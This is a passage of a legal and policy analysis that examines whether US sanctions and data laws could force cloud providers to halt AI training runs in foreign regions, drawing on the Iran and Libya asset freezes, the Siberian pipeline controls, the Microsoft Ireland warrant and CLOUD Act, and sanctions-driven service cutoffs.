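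On 19 November the Treasury published estimates that add up to about $7.7 billion. More than $4 billion of that was in American banks' foreign branches and subsidiaries, compared with just over $1 billion in commercial banks at home. A freeze limited to the United States would therefore have missed over half the money. Robert Carswell, deputy Treasury secretary at the time, later gave a higher total in *Economic Sanctions and the Iran Experience*, writing that the freeze and the measures that followed it deprived Iran of more than $12 billion in deposits, gold and other property.

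A bank could obey just by refusing to pay. The biggest banks also had a financial reason to cooperate, because they had lent Iran large sums. The Treasury's first rules did not let banks use Iran's deposits to cover those loans, but later the same day the Treasury allowed this for deposits held abroad. Citibank did so immediately, and Chase Manhattan, Bankers Trust and Manufacturers Hanover followed within two days. A cloud provider would have no such incentive to obey a suspension order, since it would lose the customer's payments.

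The freeze also hurt banks that had no part in the dispute. On 15 November, Iran was due to pay just over $4 million in interest on a $500 million loan from 11 banks, four of them not American. Its central bank, Bank Markazi, had told Chase on 5 November to make the payment from an account in New York, but the freeze began the day before the payment was due. The American majority then declared the loan in default, which angered the other four banks and put Iran's other loans at risk.

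### Why the London and Paris cases ended undecided

Iranian banks quickly turned to foreign courts. Six days after the freeze, the state-owned Bank Saderat served a writ on Amex Bank in London over a deposit of £1 million. Late the next day, Amex learned that the US government had licensed the release of deposits in currencies other than the dollar, so it could repay Bank Saderat. The government made this exception before any English judge had ruled on the freeze.

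The dollar deposits were a much bigger problem. By the end of November Bank Markazi had issued writs against the London branches of five major American banks, claiming about $3 billion. It also sued in Paris. On 3 December Citibank asked the High Court in London to declare that it did not have to repay the deposits because American law had blocked them. Field and Adam quote a lawyer who doubted that the court would hear the case much before Easter 1980.

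The High Court never decided the point, because the United States and Iran settled the hostage crisis on 19 and 20 January 1981 through agreements arranged by Algeria. The settlement provided for the transfer of the disputed deposits, which left the courts with almost nothing to decide, as *Extraterritorial Application of the U.S. Iranian Assets Control Regulations* (1981) explains. By then the freeze on dollar deposits abroad had lasted 14 months, and no foreign court had ordered any of the banks to pay. An order can therefore work for more than a year while its legality abroad is uncertain, though English or French judges might still have rejected the freeze.

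To carry out the settlement, the Treasury "directed and compelled" the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to make agreements under which the Bank of England would hold Iranian assets in escrow, as a neutral party, until both sides met agreed conditions. This is an early but limited example of IEEPA's power to compel, because the Federal Reserve Bank was acting as the government's own agent.

Carter's general trade embargo of April 1980, unlike his asset freeze, left out foreign subsidiaries that were not banks, according to Perlow's *Taking Peacetime Trade Sanctions to the Limit* (1983). Both measures rested on IEEPA and arose from the same crisis.

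### Libya's money in London

English judges did decide the question after the next freeze. Reagan restricted trade with Libya on 7 January 1986 and froze the Libyan government's property the next day. The case report *Libyan Arab Foreign Bank v. Bankers Trust Co* (1988) cites the freeze order, Executive Order 12544, which expressly covered property held by American companies' overseas branches. Bankers Trust, a New York bank, refused to pay out money that its London branch held for the Libyan Arab Foreign Bank, an affiliate of the Libyan government, and the Libyan bank sued.

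The Libyan Arab Foreign Bank had two accounts with Bankers Trust. Its payments went through the New York account, and Bankers Trust moved surplus money from there to an interest-bearing account in London. One such transfer, of about $165.2 million, was due shortly after 2 p.m. on 7 January, according to Quimbee's *Libyan Arab Foreign Bank v. Bankers Trust Co*. Bankers Trust did not make it, so that money was still in New York when the freeze began the following day. The Libyan bank claimed the London balance as well as the money that should have been transferred.

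Mr Justice Staughton gave judgment in September 1987, about 20 months after the freeze. He held that the law of the place where a bank keeps an account normally governs its duty to repay the customer. English law therefore governed the London account, even though New York law governed the other account and both belonged to a single arrangement. Payment was illegal under New York law but legal under English law, because Britain had not frozen Libyan money.

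Bankers Trust also argued that it could not pay such a large sum without breaking the law in New York, because banks normally settle large dollar payments through accounts there, where the freeze plainly applied. English courts may excuse a company from a contract if performing it would require an illegal act in another country. The judge replied that the customer was entitled to demand cash in London. Paying in dollar notes would have been extremely inconvenient, but it would not have required an illegal act in New York. *Freezing Foreign Bank Accounts*, a commentary in a British law journal, treats this point about banknotes as the key to the Libyan bank's success.

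The judge awarded the Libyan bank about $292 million, including money that should have reached London on 7 January. The US Treasury appears to have licensed the payment afterwards, so Bankers Trust could pay without defying the English judgment or breaking American law. In a second case, against Manufacturers Hanover, another English judge first allowed the bank to defend itself on points that Staughton had not considered. He eventually followed Staughton in effect, according to Ellinger's *Banks and Extra-Territorial Orders*.

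The freeze applied to the London branch as fully as to the head office, but that did not help the bank in an English court. A company can be clearly required to obey the US government and still owe its foreign customer the full amount.

### The Siberian pipeline controls

The pipeline dispute began after Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981. Reagan held the Soviet Union largely responsible, and at the end of the month he banned American companies from exporting equipment for a 3,500-mile pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. European manufacturers were using rotors from General Electric to build the gas turbines that would power the pipeline's compressors.

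The first controls left a gap because two European manufacturers already had some of the rotors and a French company had a licence from General Electric to make more. On 18 June 1982 Reagan announced that the controls would extend to equipment made by American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to equipment that foreign companies made with licensed American technology. The new rules took effect four days later and covered contracts the companies had already signed. The Commerce Department estimated that the rules affected about 13 licensees and seven subsidiaries.

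Reagan acted under the Export Administration Act of 1979, a predecessor of today's ECRA, rather than IEEPA. The Act let him restrict exports by "any person subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" for foreign policy reasons, but did not say whether this included foreign subsidiaries. Perlow found that Congress had expanded the wording of export law in 1977 without making clear how far the law should reach abroad outside an emergency. Foreign policy controls under the Act had not previously covered goods that subsidiaries made abroad without American parts.

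The government made another bold argument about licensed technology. It said that an export of technology continued for as long as the foreign company had a licence to use it, so the president could ban shipments of anything made with that technology. Perlow replied that under the Commerce Department's own rules, an export happened at the moment someone sent or disclosed the information. On that view, the president could not control designs that had reached France years earlier.

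A cloud region would give the government an easier argument. American engineers keep sending software updates and commands to foreign data centres, so officials could restrict new exports without claiming that an earlier one was still under way. It is less certain that they could use such a restriction to make the provider stop machines already running.

### Europe's objections

The European Community (1982), the forerunner of the European Union, formally protested on 12 August, arguing that the new rules were unlawful because a company's nationality depends on where it is incorporated and has its registered office, not on who owns it. The Community cited *Barcelona Traction*, a 1970 decision in which the International Court of Justice had given most weight to those two tests. It also rejected the idea that goods and technology remain American wherever they go.

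The US had laws to stop foreign governments from using American companies to enforce their boycotts. In its protest, the Community also asked why European companies should then have to carry out American trade policy towards the Soviet Union, especially when Europe had its own policy.

Many companies had signed contracts that bound them to follow American rules. Sales and licences of American technology had required such a clause since the early 1950s, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). The European Community said that a private promise could not give the US government authority that international law denied it, and condemned Washington for encouraging such promises. European governments could raise the same objection to the similar clause in AWS's customer agreement.

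### Dresser France

Dresser France, a French company that Dresser Industries of Dallas owned through a Liechtenstein firm, faced the earliest delivery date. It had agreed to supply 21 compressors using technology licensed from its parent in 1976 (Appleton 1984, *Dresser Industries*).

The French government said in July that French companies must honour their pipeline contracts. On 23 August it issued a requisition order requiring Dresser France to finish and deliver the compressors. Employees who disobeyed faced civil and criminal penalties. Dresser Industries and its subsidiary sued in Washington the same day to prevent American sanctions, according to Judge Joyce Hens Green's court order.

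Three compressors left for the Soviet port of Riga on 26 August. Two hours after the ship sailed, the Commerce Department asked for an order temporarily denying Dresser France all American export privileges. A department hearing officer granted it that day. The order revoked the company's outstanding licences and barred it from any transaction in goods or technical data exported from the United States. Creusot-Loire, the French contractor that had ordered the compressors, received the same penalty even though it was not an American subsidiary.

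The American penalty came quickly but did not stop the shipment. Dresser France also said it already had all the American technology it needed for the Soviet contract, so cutting off new supplies could not stop it from building the remaining compressors. According to Perlow, Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige estimated that the penalties would cost each of four European companies between $75 million and $600 million in sales over three years. American companies would lose about $600 million.

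Twelve days later the Commerce Department narrowed the ban on Dresser France to oil and gas equipment and technology. Officials were worried about John Brown, a financially troubled Scottish turbine maker that was about to make its own shipment. The original penalty might have ruined it and embarrassed Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher, one of Reagan's closest allies. John Brown went ahead with its shipment and received the narrower ban, as did companies in Italy and West Germany.

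The case also raised the question of whether an American parent can control a subsidiary that has received contrary orders from its own government. The president of Dresser's compressor group testified that he had the authority to tell Dresser France whether to obey the French order. He chose to disregard the American controls. US government lawyers said this proved the parent had real control. They also accused Dresser France of encouraging the French government to issue the order, which would weaken any claim that it had acted under compulsion. Appleton thought Dresser Industries might have held the compressors back if Washington had put more pressure on the parent.

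American judges twice refused to block the penalty. Both rulings applied the ordinary test for emergency relief and did not decide whether the president had power over foreign subsidiaries, which was the most important legal question in the case. The dispute ended before a full trial, so that question remained open.

### The Sensor ruling and the end of the controls

Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of an American group, had promised a French company equipment for use in the Soviet Union. It refused to deliver because of the American controls, and the customer sued it in The Hague. Unlike Dresser France, which had its own government's order to protect it when it defied the United States, Sensor had to defend itself in its own country for trying to comply.

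The court ruled against Sensor on 17 September 1982, less than three months after the controls took effect, and ordered it to deliver or pay a daily penalty. The case report *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1992) lists several grounds the court considered on which the United States might claim authority over a Dutch company. One was nationality, but Sensor was Dutch. Another was the protective principle, under which a state may act against conduct abroad that threatens its security. Appleton reports that the court would accept this principle for American subsidiaries only if national security or the country's creditworthiness was at stake.

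The American government had made that argument harder by using the foreign policy section of the export law instead of the national security section. An order to suspend a dangerous AI model would almost certainly rely on national security, so the Sensor ruling leaves some room for such an order. The European Community's version of the protective principle was stricter, covering only conduct that countries with developed legal systems generally treat as a crime. Training a large AI model would not ordinarily meet that test, though helping someone build a weapon might.

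Reagan announced the end of the pipeline controls on 13 November 1982, less than five months after extending them to Europe. He said the allies had reached substantial agreement on trade with the Soviet bloc. Three hours later, the French foreign ministry said France was not a party to any such agreement. Appleton calls the controls an "overwhelming failure" because martial law continued in Poland and experts expected the embargo to delay the pipeline by only months.

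European governments resisted in different ways. While France was issuing orders, Italy had promised that its companies would honour their contracts but had not yet told them to deliver, according to the CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline*. An American cloud provider with regions in several European countries could likewise face a counter-order in one and only a diplomatic protest in another.

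### From bank deposits and compressors to a cloud region

A suspension order would resemble both the bank freezes and the pipeline embargo. The table compares a deposit at Bankers Trust in London, the compressors at Dresser France, and a hypothetical training run on 20,000 chips in a hyperscaler's European region.

| | Deposit in London | Compressors in France | Training run in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
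| Local business | A branch of the American bank | A subsidiary | Usually a subsidiary |
| What obedience requires | Refusing to pay | Keeping the goods in France | Stopping the machines and refusing to restart them |
| Who can carry it out | The bank | Managers in France, perhaps on orders from Dallas | Engineers in Europe or the United States |
| What a later judgment can provide | The money | The goods or damages | Damages, and perhaps the checkpoints |
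| What the host government can do | Leave its courts free to order payment | Requisition the goods | Order staff to keep the machines running |

The cloud region is legally closer to Dresser France, because a subsidiary usually runs it, but in practice it may be closer to the London branch. Dresser's managers in Dallas could not physically keep a compressor off a ship in France, while a cloud provider's engineers in Seattle may be able to stop machines in Frankfurt themselves. If so, the American government could direct its order at the parent and avoid the argument about subsidiaries it had with Europe in 1982.

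Dresser France could finish its contract with designs it had received years earlier, but a cloud region needs a continuing supply of software and chips, so a temporary denial order like the one of August 1982 might gradually disable it. But the order would harm every hospital, bank and government office that used the region, as well as the AI developer. Officials who softened a penalty to save one Scottish manufacturer would probably hesitate to impose one on a large part of Europe's cloud.

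The bank cases are least helpful for judging the effects of delay. A frozen deposit is a debt, and a court can order the bank to pay it later with interest. The Libyan bank lost the use of its money for about 20 months but eventually received nearly all it would have had without the freeze. A court cannot restore the computing time lost when a training run is stopped. The developer might recover its costs and could restart from a checkpoint if it got one back, but competitors could have trained and released better models by then. An English or Dutch ruling against the provider would therefore repair much less of the harm than a similar ruling against a bank.

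For the same reason, a customer would want a ruling within days. Sensor's customer got one quickly compared with ordinary litigation, but it was waiting for a delivery, not trying to save a running computation. A court could order the cloud subsidiary to restore service and impose a penalty for each day of delay. The subsidiary might then have to pay while its American parent withheld the software needed to restore service.

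The Bankers Trust judgment suggests that a court might also ask whether a cloud provider could keep a European region running without an illegal act in the United States. Bankers Trust could, at least in theory, have paid in London by handing over banknotes, with no illegal act in New York. A cloud provider could argue that running the region requires constant work by engineers and systems in the United States, which the order would make illegal. If so, it would have a better excuse under English law than Bankers Trust did, but the excuse would be weak if European staff could run the region alone. AWS's German customers have contracts under Luxembourg law, so the English rule would not govern their claims, and the clause letting AWS end a contract at a government's request might decide the case first.

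### If the host government orders the machines to keep running

A European government could follow the French example and order the local cloud company to continue the training run. It could threaten staff with penalties and send police to the site. France had to rely on a requisition order, but the EU now also has a blocking statute that forbids European companies from obeying the American laws it lists.

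The order might work if it arrived before the provider stopped the run. The control plane, the systems that create, change and stop rented machines, can be separate from the machines that do the customer's work. Local technicians might block commands from abroad by cutting the region's outside connections, and a job already in progress might continue for some time. But if replacing failed chips and restarting the job depend on systems in the United States, the government in Europe might keep the run going for a few hours or days but be unable to finish it.

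The order would be much less useful if the machines had already stopped. Police could stop anyone from removing the chips and the stored checkpoints, but they could not restart the software. To restart the cluster, the government would need either the American parent's cooperation or enough skilled people in Europe to do it without the parent.

Timing therefore favours the United States more than it did in 1982. France issued its requisition order 66 days after Reagan announced the extension, three days before the ship sailed. Carter's freeze took effect less than two and a half hours after Miller's telephone call. If Washington prepared a suspension order as carefully as that freeze, and the provider stopped the machines remotely, the host government might first hear of the order from the customer whose training run had ended. A public threat or a long negotiation would remove that advantage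 by giving the host government time to prepare its own order and the customer time to copy its checkpoints to another provider.

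## The Microsoft Ireland warrant and the CLOUD Act: an order to hand over data, not to stop work

In December 2013 a federal judge in New York ordered Microsoft to hand over a customer's emails stored in a data centre in Ireland. The case became the best-known American dispute over whether a cloud provider must act on its computers abroad because it is based in the United States. Congress changed the law before the Supreme Court decided the case.

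### A warrant for emails in Dublin

Investigators believed someone was using an MSN email account for drug trafficking. On 4 December 2013, Magistrate Judge James Francis issued a warrant for the account's contents under the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law that protects data held by service providers and sets out how the government can obtain it. The government served the warrant on Microsoft at its headquarters in Washington State.

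Microsoft found that the emails were in Dublin, in a data centre run by a wholly owned subsidiary. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, later explained in *Microsoft v. United States* (2016) that Microsoft stored emails near where customers said they lived and did not check whether this was true. Microsoft handed over the account information it kept in the United States but refused to fetch the emails. It admitted that staff in some of its American offices could collect data from any of its servers worldwide, so nobody would have needed to go to Ireland.

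Francis refused to quash the warrant, and Chief Judge Loretta Preska upheld his decision. Microsoft and the government then agreed that she should hold the company in contempt, because an appeal normally requires a contempt finding. Amazon, Apple, Verizon, Cisco and other companies supported Microsoft on appeal. Ireland also filed a brief, a far milder response than France's requisition order in 1982.

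The 1986 Act gives providers a complete defence if they rely in good faith on a warrant, so Microsoft could have obeyed without much fear of an American lawsuit. It fought the warrant anyway, presumably because it wanted foreign customers to trust it with their data. A provider might likewise fight a suspension order, even though IEEPA offers similar protection.

### Two views of where the act took place

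American courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. This presumption against extraterritoriality is partly meant to prevent accidental clashes with foreign law. The Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* set out two steps for applying it. A court first looks for a clear sign that Congress wanted the provision to apply abroad. If there is none, the court identifies the provision's "focus", the conduct or interest it mainly addresses, and asks whether the events relevant to that focus happened in the United States. If they did, the provision can still apply, even if other events happened abroad.

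The government conceded that the warrant provisions did not apply abroad, so the case depended on the second step. The government argued that the provisions focused on disclosure, and that Microsoft would disclose the emails in the United States. Francis had similarly reasoned that the warrant required Microsoft to act only within the United States and did not involve sending American officers to Ireland.

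On 14 July 2016 the Second Circuit ruled for Microsoft. Judge Susan Carney wrote that the provisions focused on privacy, and that the invasion would happen where Microsoft seized the emails, in Dublin. She thought Francis had given too little weight to Microsoft's need to interact with a data centre in another country's jurisdiction.

The government also compared the warrant to a subpoena, which can require a company to produce its documents wherever they are. Carney replied that warrants are traditionally limited to American territory. The subpoena cases also involved companies' own records, including banks' records of their customers' accounts, whereas Microsoft was storing emails in which the customer had a privacy interest.

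The same disagreement could arise over a suspension order. On Francis's reasoning, an order to an engineer in Seattle is domestic even if the machines that stop are in Frankfurt. On Carney's, a court would have to decide whether IEEPA mainly addresses Americans' dealings with foreigners, which would place the relevant act in Seattle, or the property itself, which would place it in Frankfurt. The first reading seems more natural for a law about foreign threats and foreign-owned property, and it would favour the government. But stopping a training run has a greater effect abroad than copying emails, because the customer would still have had the original emails in Dublin.

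Francis also worried that criminals could put their emails out of reach by lying about where they lived. An AI developer would not have to lie, because cloud customers choose their own region.

### How Congress ended the case

In January 2017 the Second Circuit's judges split four to four on whether to rehear the case, which left the ruling in place. The dissenting opinions are in *Microsoft Corp. v. United States* (2017). The Federalist Society's *Second Circuit Issues Landmark Decision Regarding Electronic Privacy* reports that even Judge Gerard Lynch, who had agreed with the 2016 result, thought Congress should update the law.

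Other American courts disagreed with the ruling, but some providers began refusing to produce data they stored abroad, even when Americans were under investigation for crimes at home. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) describes the official alternative, a request to the foreign government under a mutual legal assistance treaty. Such a request can take many months.

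The Supreme Court heard the government's appeal on 27 February 2018. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg suggested that Congress should be the one to regulate "this brave new world", the New York Times reported. Congress did so 24 days later by passing the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act, as part of a spending bill. The government then obtained a new warrant under the Act. On 17 April the U.S. Supreme Court (2018) declared the case moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide, and vacated the appeals court's judgment. Carney's reasoning therefore binds no court, though judges may still find it persuasive.

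Microsoft had held back the emails for more than four years. The delay hampered the investigation, but the emails were still available afterwards. If a provider resisted a suspension order for that long, the training run would finish and the order would be pointless. A government that wanted to stop a run would need a power that takes effect before the litigation, as Carter's freeze did in 1979.

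### Data within a provider's control

The CLOUD Act added section 2713 to the part of Title 18 of the U.S. Code that contains the 1986 law. The section requires providers to meet their existing obligations to "preserve, backup, or disclose" customers' communications and records within their "possession, custody, or control", whether stored inside or outside the United States.

The section covers any "remote computing service", which the 1986 law defines as offering the public "computer storage or processing services". A hyperscaler that rents out AI chips appears to fit that definition. Congress was thinking partly of time-sharing, in which customers used the processing power of someone else's computer, a business more like AI chip rental than email.

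*Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (2020), an article co-written by the law professor Peter Swire, explains that the CLOUD Act replaced location with control as the test for whether a provider must hand over data. The Act does not define "control." American courts have long used the term in disputes over evidence, but they disagree about what it means. Some ask whether a company has a legal right to obtain the documents, while others ask whether it could obtain them in practice.

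The difference between the legal and practical tests matters when a foreign subsidiary holds the data. If Microsoft had denied having control of the emails, it would probably have lost under both tests, because it owned the whole Dublin subsidiary and its American staff could collect them. A parent whose European subsidiary kept its own passwords and locked out American staff would have a better case under the practical test. This is one reason some European cloud services are designed to resist foreign orders. Under the legal test, a court might still expect the parent to use its rights as owner to get the data.

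The Act does not bring the foreign subsidiary under American jurisdiction. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the Act did not extend jurisdiction to any new companies, and a court must still find that the company has sufficient connections with the United States. Prosecutors can avoid the question of jurisdiction over the subsidiary by serving the American parent.

Evidence about control of data might also help the government argue in a sanctions case that the parent company controls the machines. But an engineer might have permission to read stored data without having permission to shut down a cluster, and a court would have to interpret "control" separately in each law.

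### How a provider can challenge an order

The *CLOUD Act* (2018) also created a motion that lets a provider ask a court to change or quash an order for the contents of communications. The provider has 14 days from receiving the order to file, unless the government or the court allows longer. It must reasonably believe that the customer is not a US person and does not live in the United States, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government".

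A government qualifies only if it has a CLOUD Act agreement in force with the United States and gives providers similar opportunities to object. The court may then grant the motion only if disclosure really would break that government's law, the customer is foreign, and the interests of justice favour the provider. On the last point, the judge carries out a comity analysis, which means weighing respect for the other country's laws against American interests. The factors include:

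- how much each government cares about the disclosure, and how important the information is to the investigation;
- what penalties the provider or its employees might face abroad;
- how closely the customer and the provider are connected to the United States; and
- whether investigators could get the information in time by a less damaging route.

This motion would not currently help any of the three imagined customers in a European Union region, because the American laboratory is a US person and no EU government qualifies. A provider could still raise a conflict with German or Dutch law under the older, judge-made comity rules, which the Act expressly leaves in place. The motion also covers only the contents of communications, so a provider cannot use it to challenge a demand for billing records or other account information.

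While the motion is pending, the provider must preserve the data but does not normally have to produce it. This protects both sides because a copy can sit untouched until the judge decides. A similar procedure would be much harder to design for a suspension order. A court could have the provider save a checkpoint and pause the run while the parties argued, but the customer would be going to court to avoid that pause.

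### Agreements with Britain and Australia

The agreements let investigators in each country send orders to providers in the other without going through the other country's government. They remove legal barriers to disclosure but do not oblige a provider to comply. A foreign partner may use them only for serious crime, may not target Americans or people in the United States, and must make its orders subject to independent review. The Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* (2018) noted a debate over whether such conditions protect privacy and human rights well enough.

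Only two agreements are in force. Britain's was signed in 2019 and took effect on 3 October 2022, and Australia's was signed in December 2021 and took effect in 2024. Each expires after five years unless renewed, and the Justice Department has already renewed Britain's. The legal website Lawfare reported that Britain had sent American providers 20,142 requests by October 2024, almost all for wiretaps.

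Relations with Britain have since become more difficult. According to *Unpacking and Updating the CLOUD Act* (Daskal, 2026), Britain used its agreement to support a demand that Apple make encrypted data accessible, although the Act says such agreements cannot create a duty to decrypt. In November 2026, a British tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a secret notice about its iCloud encryption (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*).

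Talks with the European Union have made little progress. The U.S. Department of Justice's *CLOUD Act Resources* lists a September 2019 joint statement on negotiations and a March 2023 announcement that they would resume. They had stalled again by March 2026, according to Daskal, who wants Congress to state expressly that the United States can make an agreement with a body like the EU. Daskal also describes the Canadian talks as stalled, though Senator Ron Wyden calls them ongoing in a letter.

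Since 18 August 2026, the EU has had its own system, which lets authorities in one member state serve binding orders to produce or preserve evidence directly on a provider elsewhere in the EU (Judge-Raza, *EU e-Evidence*, 2026). In November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave American diplomats until 19 December to defend the CLOUD Act against foreign objections, according to a Reuters story summarised by EconoTimes (2026).

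An EU agreement would help American investigators get a European developer's records, and would let providers file the special motion. It would not cover an order to stop the developer's work, because these agreements concern access to electronic data.

### Why the Act cannot stop a training run

The three verbs in section 2713 (preserve, back up and disclose) all concern information. A provider can do all three with a checkpoint while the customer's chips keep computing. The government might argue that it needs a perfect record of the machines at one moment, and that the provider must pause them to make it. Even if a court accepted this, the pause would be justified only until the provider had made the copy. Nothing in the section would let the government stop the customer from restarting.

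This limit seems deliberate. The 1986 law expressly covers companies that sell computer processing, yet Congress gave the government access only to information they hold. IEEPA, by contrast, includes powers to "prohibit" and "prevent" the use of property.

The Act also depends on legal process elsewhere in the 1986 law. To get recent emails, investigators need a warrant, which requires a judge to find probable cause that a specific crime has occurred or is occurring. To get other customer records, they need a court order based on specific facts showing that the records are relevant to a criminal investigation. They can get basic subscriber details with a subpoena. Training a large AI model is not ordinarily a crime. Prosecutors might have grounds for a warrant if they suspected that the developer had stolen the model or was breaking sanctions, but not merely because officials thought the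 model was dangerous.

### What the Act could add to a suspension order

The government would first need to know who was running the job, and the Act could help it find out. The 2013 warrant covered the account holder's name, address, telephone numbers, login times, internet addresses and sources of payment. A cloud provider would hold similar information about an AI developer, along with records of how many chips it rented and when. The government could use these records to find a customer hiding behind a shell company or several accounts, but it would need further technical evidence to identify a training run.

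Investigators might also obtain the checkpoints. The 1986 law covers material created by processing what a customer sends to a remote computing service, and a half-trained model reasonably fits that description. But a provider could hand over only what it has, and investigators would learn little from a checkpoint encrypted with a key that only the customer holds.

These powers could be most useful against the American laboratory, because the 1986 law, unlike IEEPA, does not require a foreign interest. But the law requires a criminal investigation for most of the useful records, so it would not cover every case that IEEPA leaves out.

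The law also generally bars providers from giving customers' records to the government except through the law's own procedures, so a provider might argue that officials have to follow those procedures even in an emergency under IEEPA. But a provider may volunteer information if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a risk of death or serious injury requires immediate disclosure. If a customer's model posed such a risk, Amazon or Microsoft could warn the government without waiting for a warrant.

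Keeping a planned order secret could also be difficult. Justice Department policy encourages prosecutors to seek a business customer's data from the business itself where possible, and Daskal proposes putting this policy into law. But asking a developer about its training run would warn it that an order might follow.

### Whether the Act weakens claims under other laws

A lawyer opposing a suspension order could cite the CLOUD Act as evidence that Congress is explicit when it wants a law to apply abroad. Section 2713 expressly applies wherever the data is stored, and the 2012 Iran legislation expressly covers American-owned foreign companies. IEEPA contains no similar statement about machines in foreign data centres. The lawyer could also argue that the CLOUD Act, passed in 2018, includes a procedure for conflicts with foreign law, and that Congress would hardly have left one out of IEEPA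 if it had meant to let a president stop computers abroad.

The government would reply that sanctions have always bound Americans abroad. Carter's 1979 freeze covered American banks' foreign offices, and Congress has amended IEEPA several times since without ending that practice. IEEPA is also aimed at foreign threats, whereas Congress wrote the law in the Microsoft case to protect the privacy of people in the United States. That law also uses the word "warrant", which traditionally implies territorial limits.

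The Justice Department maintains that section 2713, added by the CLOUD Act, only confirmed what American law already required. If so, Congress was correcting one appeals court, not creating a rule that every statute must mention foreign locations. The department lost in that court and so has an interest in this reading, but it is plausible because Congress acted so soon after the Supreme Court argument.

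The reply is convincing if the order is addressed to the American parent, but the Iran legislation makes the reply less convincing if the order is addressed directly to a foreign subsidiary.

Congress could remove much of the doubt by requiring providers to suspend a specified workload on any machine within their possession, custody or control, wherever that machine is. It would also have to decide who could issue the order, what danger would justify it, and how quickly a judge had to review it.

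## Sanctioned customers who lost cloud services: Amsterdam Trade Bank, the ICC prosecutor and Nayara Energy

A government can cause a customer to lose cloud services without issuing an order to the provider, by putting the customer on a sanctions list and leaving the provider to comply. Amsterdam Trade Bank lost its Microsoft systems this way in 2022, and the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy lost its email in 2025. The chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) also lost his email account in 2025, though Microsoft disputes that it switched it off.

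### How a provider screens its customers

Cloud providers have to screen their customers to find out whether any have been sanctioned, because OFAC does not normally notify them. Screening means comparing customers' details (names, addresses, tax numbers) with the government's sanctions lists. A provider should do this when a customer signs up and again whenever the lists change. Software finds possible matches, and staff then decide which ones are real.

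Matching customers' names against the sanctions list misses some frozen companies, because a freeze extends to any company at least half owned by designated persons. Under this 50 percent rule, OFAC counts indirect stakes and adds designated owners' stakes together. If one designated investor owns 30% of a company and another owns 25%, the company's property is frozen. To find these companies, a provider must research who owns its customers and who owns those owners. The rule counts only ownership, so a designated person who runs a company but holds few shares does not trigger it.

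Once staff confirm a match, the provider suspends the account and freezes the customer's property. It must also report that property to OFAC, as the U.S. Treasury (2022) noted when it announced new sanctions on Russia. The provider may not return the property without a licence from OFAC. This can be a general licence, which is a published exception for any transaction that fits its terms, or a specific licence, which OFAC grants to one applicant, sometimes after months of waiting.

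OFAC often issues a general licence alongside a designation to give companies time to end their dealings in an orderly way, and it decides how much time to allow. On 6 April 2022 it designated Russia's largest state-owned bank, Sberbank, and its largest private bank, Alfa-Bank. OFAC's *General License No. 22* gave companies one week to wind down their dealings with Sberbank, while OFAC's *General License No. 23* (2022) gave them a month for Alfa-Bank. These licences allow companies to continue their dealings temporarily but do not require them to.

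The penalties encourage providers to cut off customers sooner than the law requires. The government can impose a civil penalty without proving intent, so a provider can be liable for serving a customer it did not know was on the sanctions list. A provider that acts early loses some revenue and may face a lawsuit, but OFAC will not fine it for doing so.

### What Microsoft's screening missed

In April 2023 Microsoft agreed to pay about $2.98 million to settle 1,339 apparent sanctions violations between July 2012 and April 2019. According to OFAC (2023), the software and services involved were worth about $12.1 million and went to more than 100 designated or blocked persons and to users in sanctioned places. The Ukraine and Russia programme accounted for 1,252 of the violations, Cuba for 54, Iran for 30 and Syria for three. The Commerce Department imposed a separate penalty of $624,013, less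 a credit of $276,382, for related breaches of export controls. That case concerned Microsoft's Russian subsidiary, and BIS reported that Microsoft admitted the conduct.

Microsoft made many of the sales through resellers. In Russia, its local subsidiary looked for customers and helped negotiate bulk deals, but a reseller agreed on the final price and signed the contract with the customer. Microsoft's Irish subsidiary billed the reseller once a year, and the reseller billed the customer. Microsoft often had no complete or accurate record of who was using its software.

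Microsoft also missed customers whose identities it knew. Its screening did not combine the names, addresses and tax numbers held in different databases. It missed companies that were not on OFAC's sanctions list but were majority-owned by people on it, as well as names written in Cyrillic or Chinese, although many customers in Russia and China supplied their details in those scripts. In some cases Microsoft was slow to recheck existing customers after OFAC changed the list. Some employees in Russia deliberately evaded the controls. After Microsoft rejected a subsidiary of the designated company Stroygazmontazh, they placed orders for the subsidiary under a pseudonym.

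OFAC found no evidence that Microsoft's American managers knew about any of this at the time, but it penalised the company. The maximum penalty was about $405 million. Microsoft paid less than 1% of that because OFAC did not consider the violations egregious, and because the company had discovered and reported them itself and had since spent heavily on compliance.

The settlement also covered Microsoft's Irish and Russian subsidiaries, neither of which is ordinarily a US person. Their customers' downloads and activations relied partly on servers in the United States, so OFAC treated the business as an export of American software and services. A designation might reach a hyperscaler's European region in the same way if the systems that manage its machines run partly in the United States. Because Microsoft settled, no court tested OFAC's reasoning.

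A customer renting 20,000 AI chips would find it harder to hide than a buyer of office software, because the provider would probably negotiate the contract directly and know a good deal about the customer. But a developer could rent through an intermediary or disguise its ownership, and the provider might then keep serving it for some time after OFAC designated its parent.

Microsoft closed the accounts of the designated customers it found and deactivated their licence keys. It now screens its data continuously, not just at the time of a sale, and has updated its "suspension and shutdown" procedures for disabling a sanctioned customer's access. The government could therefore rely on a large provider's existing routine for cutting off customers.

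### How Amsterdam Trade Bank lost its systems

Amsterdam Trade Bank (ATB) was a Dutch bank with about 23,000 private account holders. Alfa-Bank owned 78% of it, according to *Russia sanctions impacting insolvencies* (Wessels, 2023), a column by a specialist in European insolvency law. The 50 percent rule would therefore have applied to ATB as soon as the United States designated Alfa-Bank. The Treasury also designated ATB by name, so companies did not have to trace its owners.

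The main events in 2022 were:

- 24 March: Britain sanctioned Alfa-Bank and allowed 30 days for winding down.
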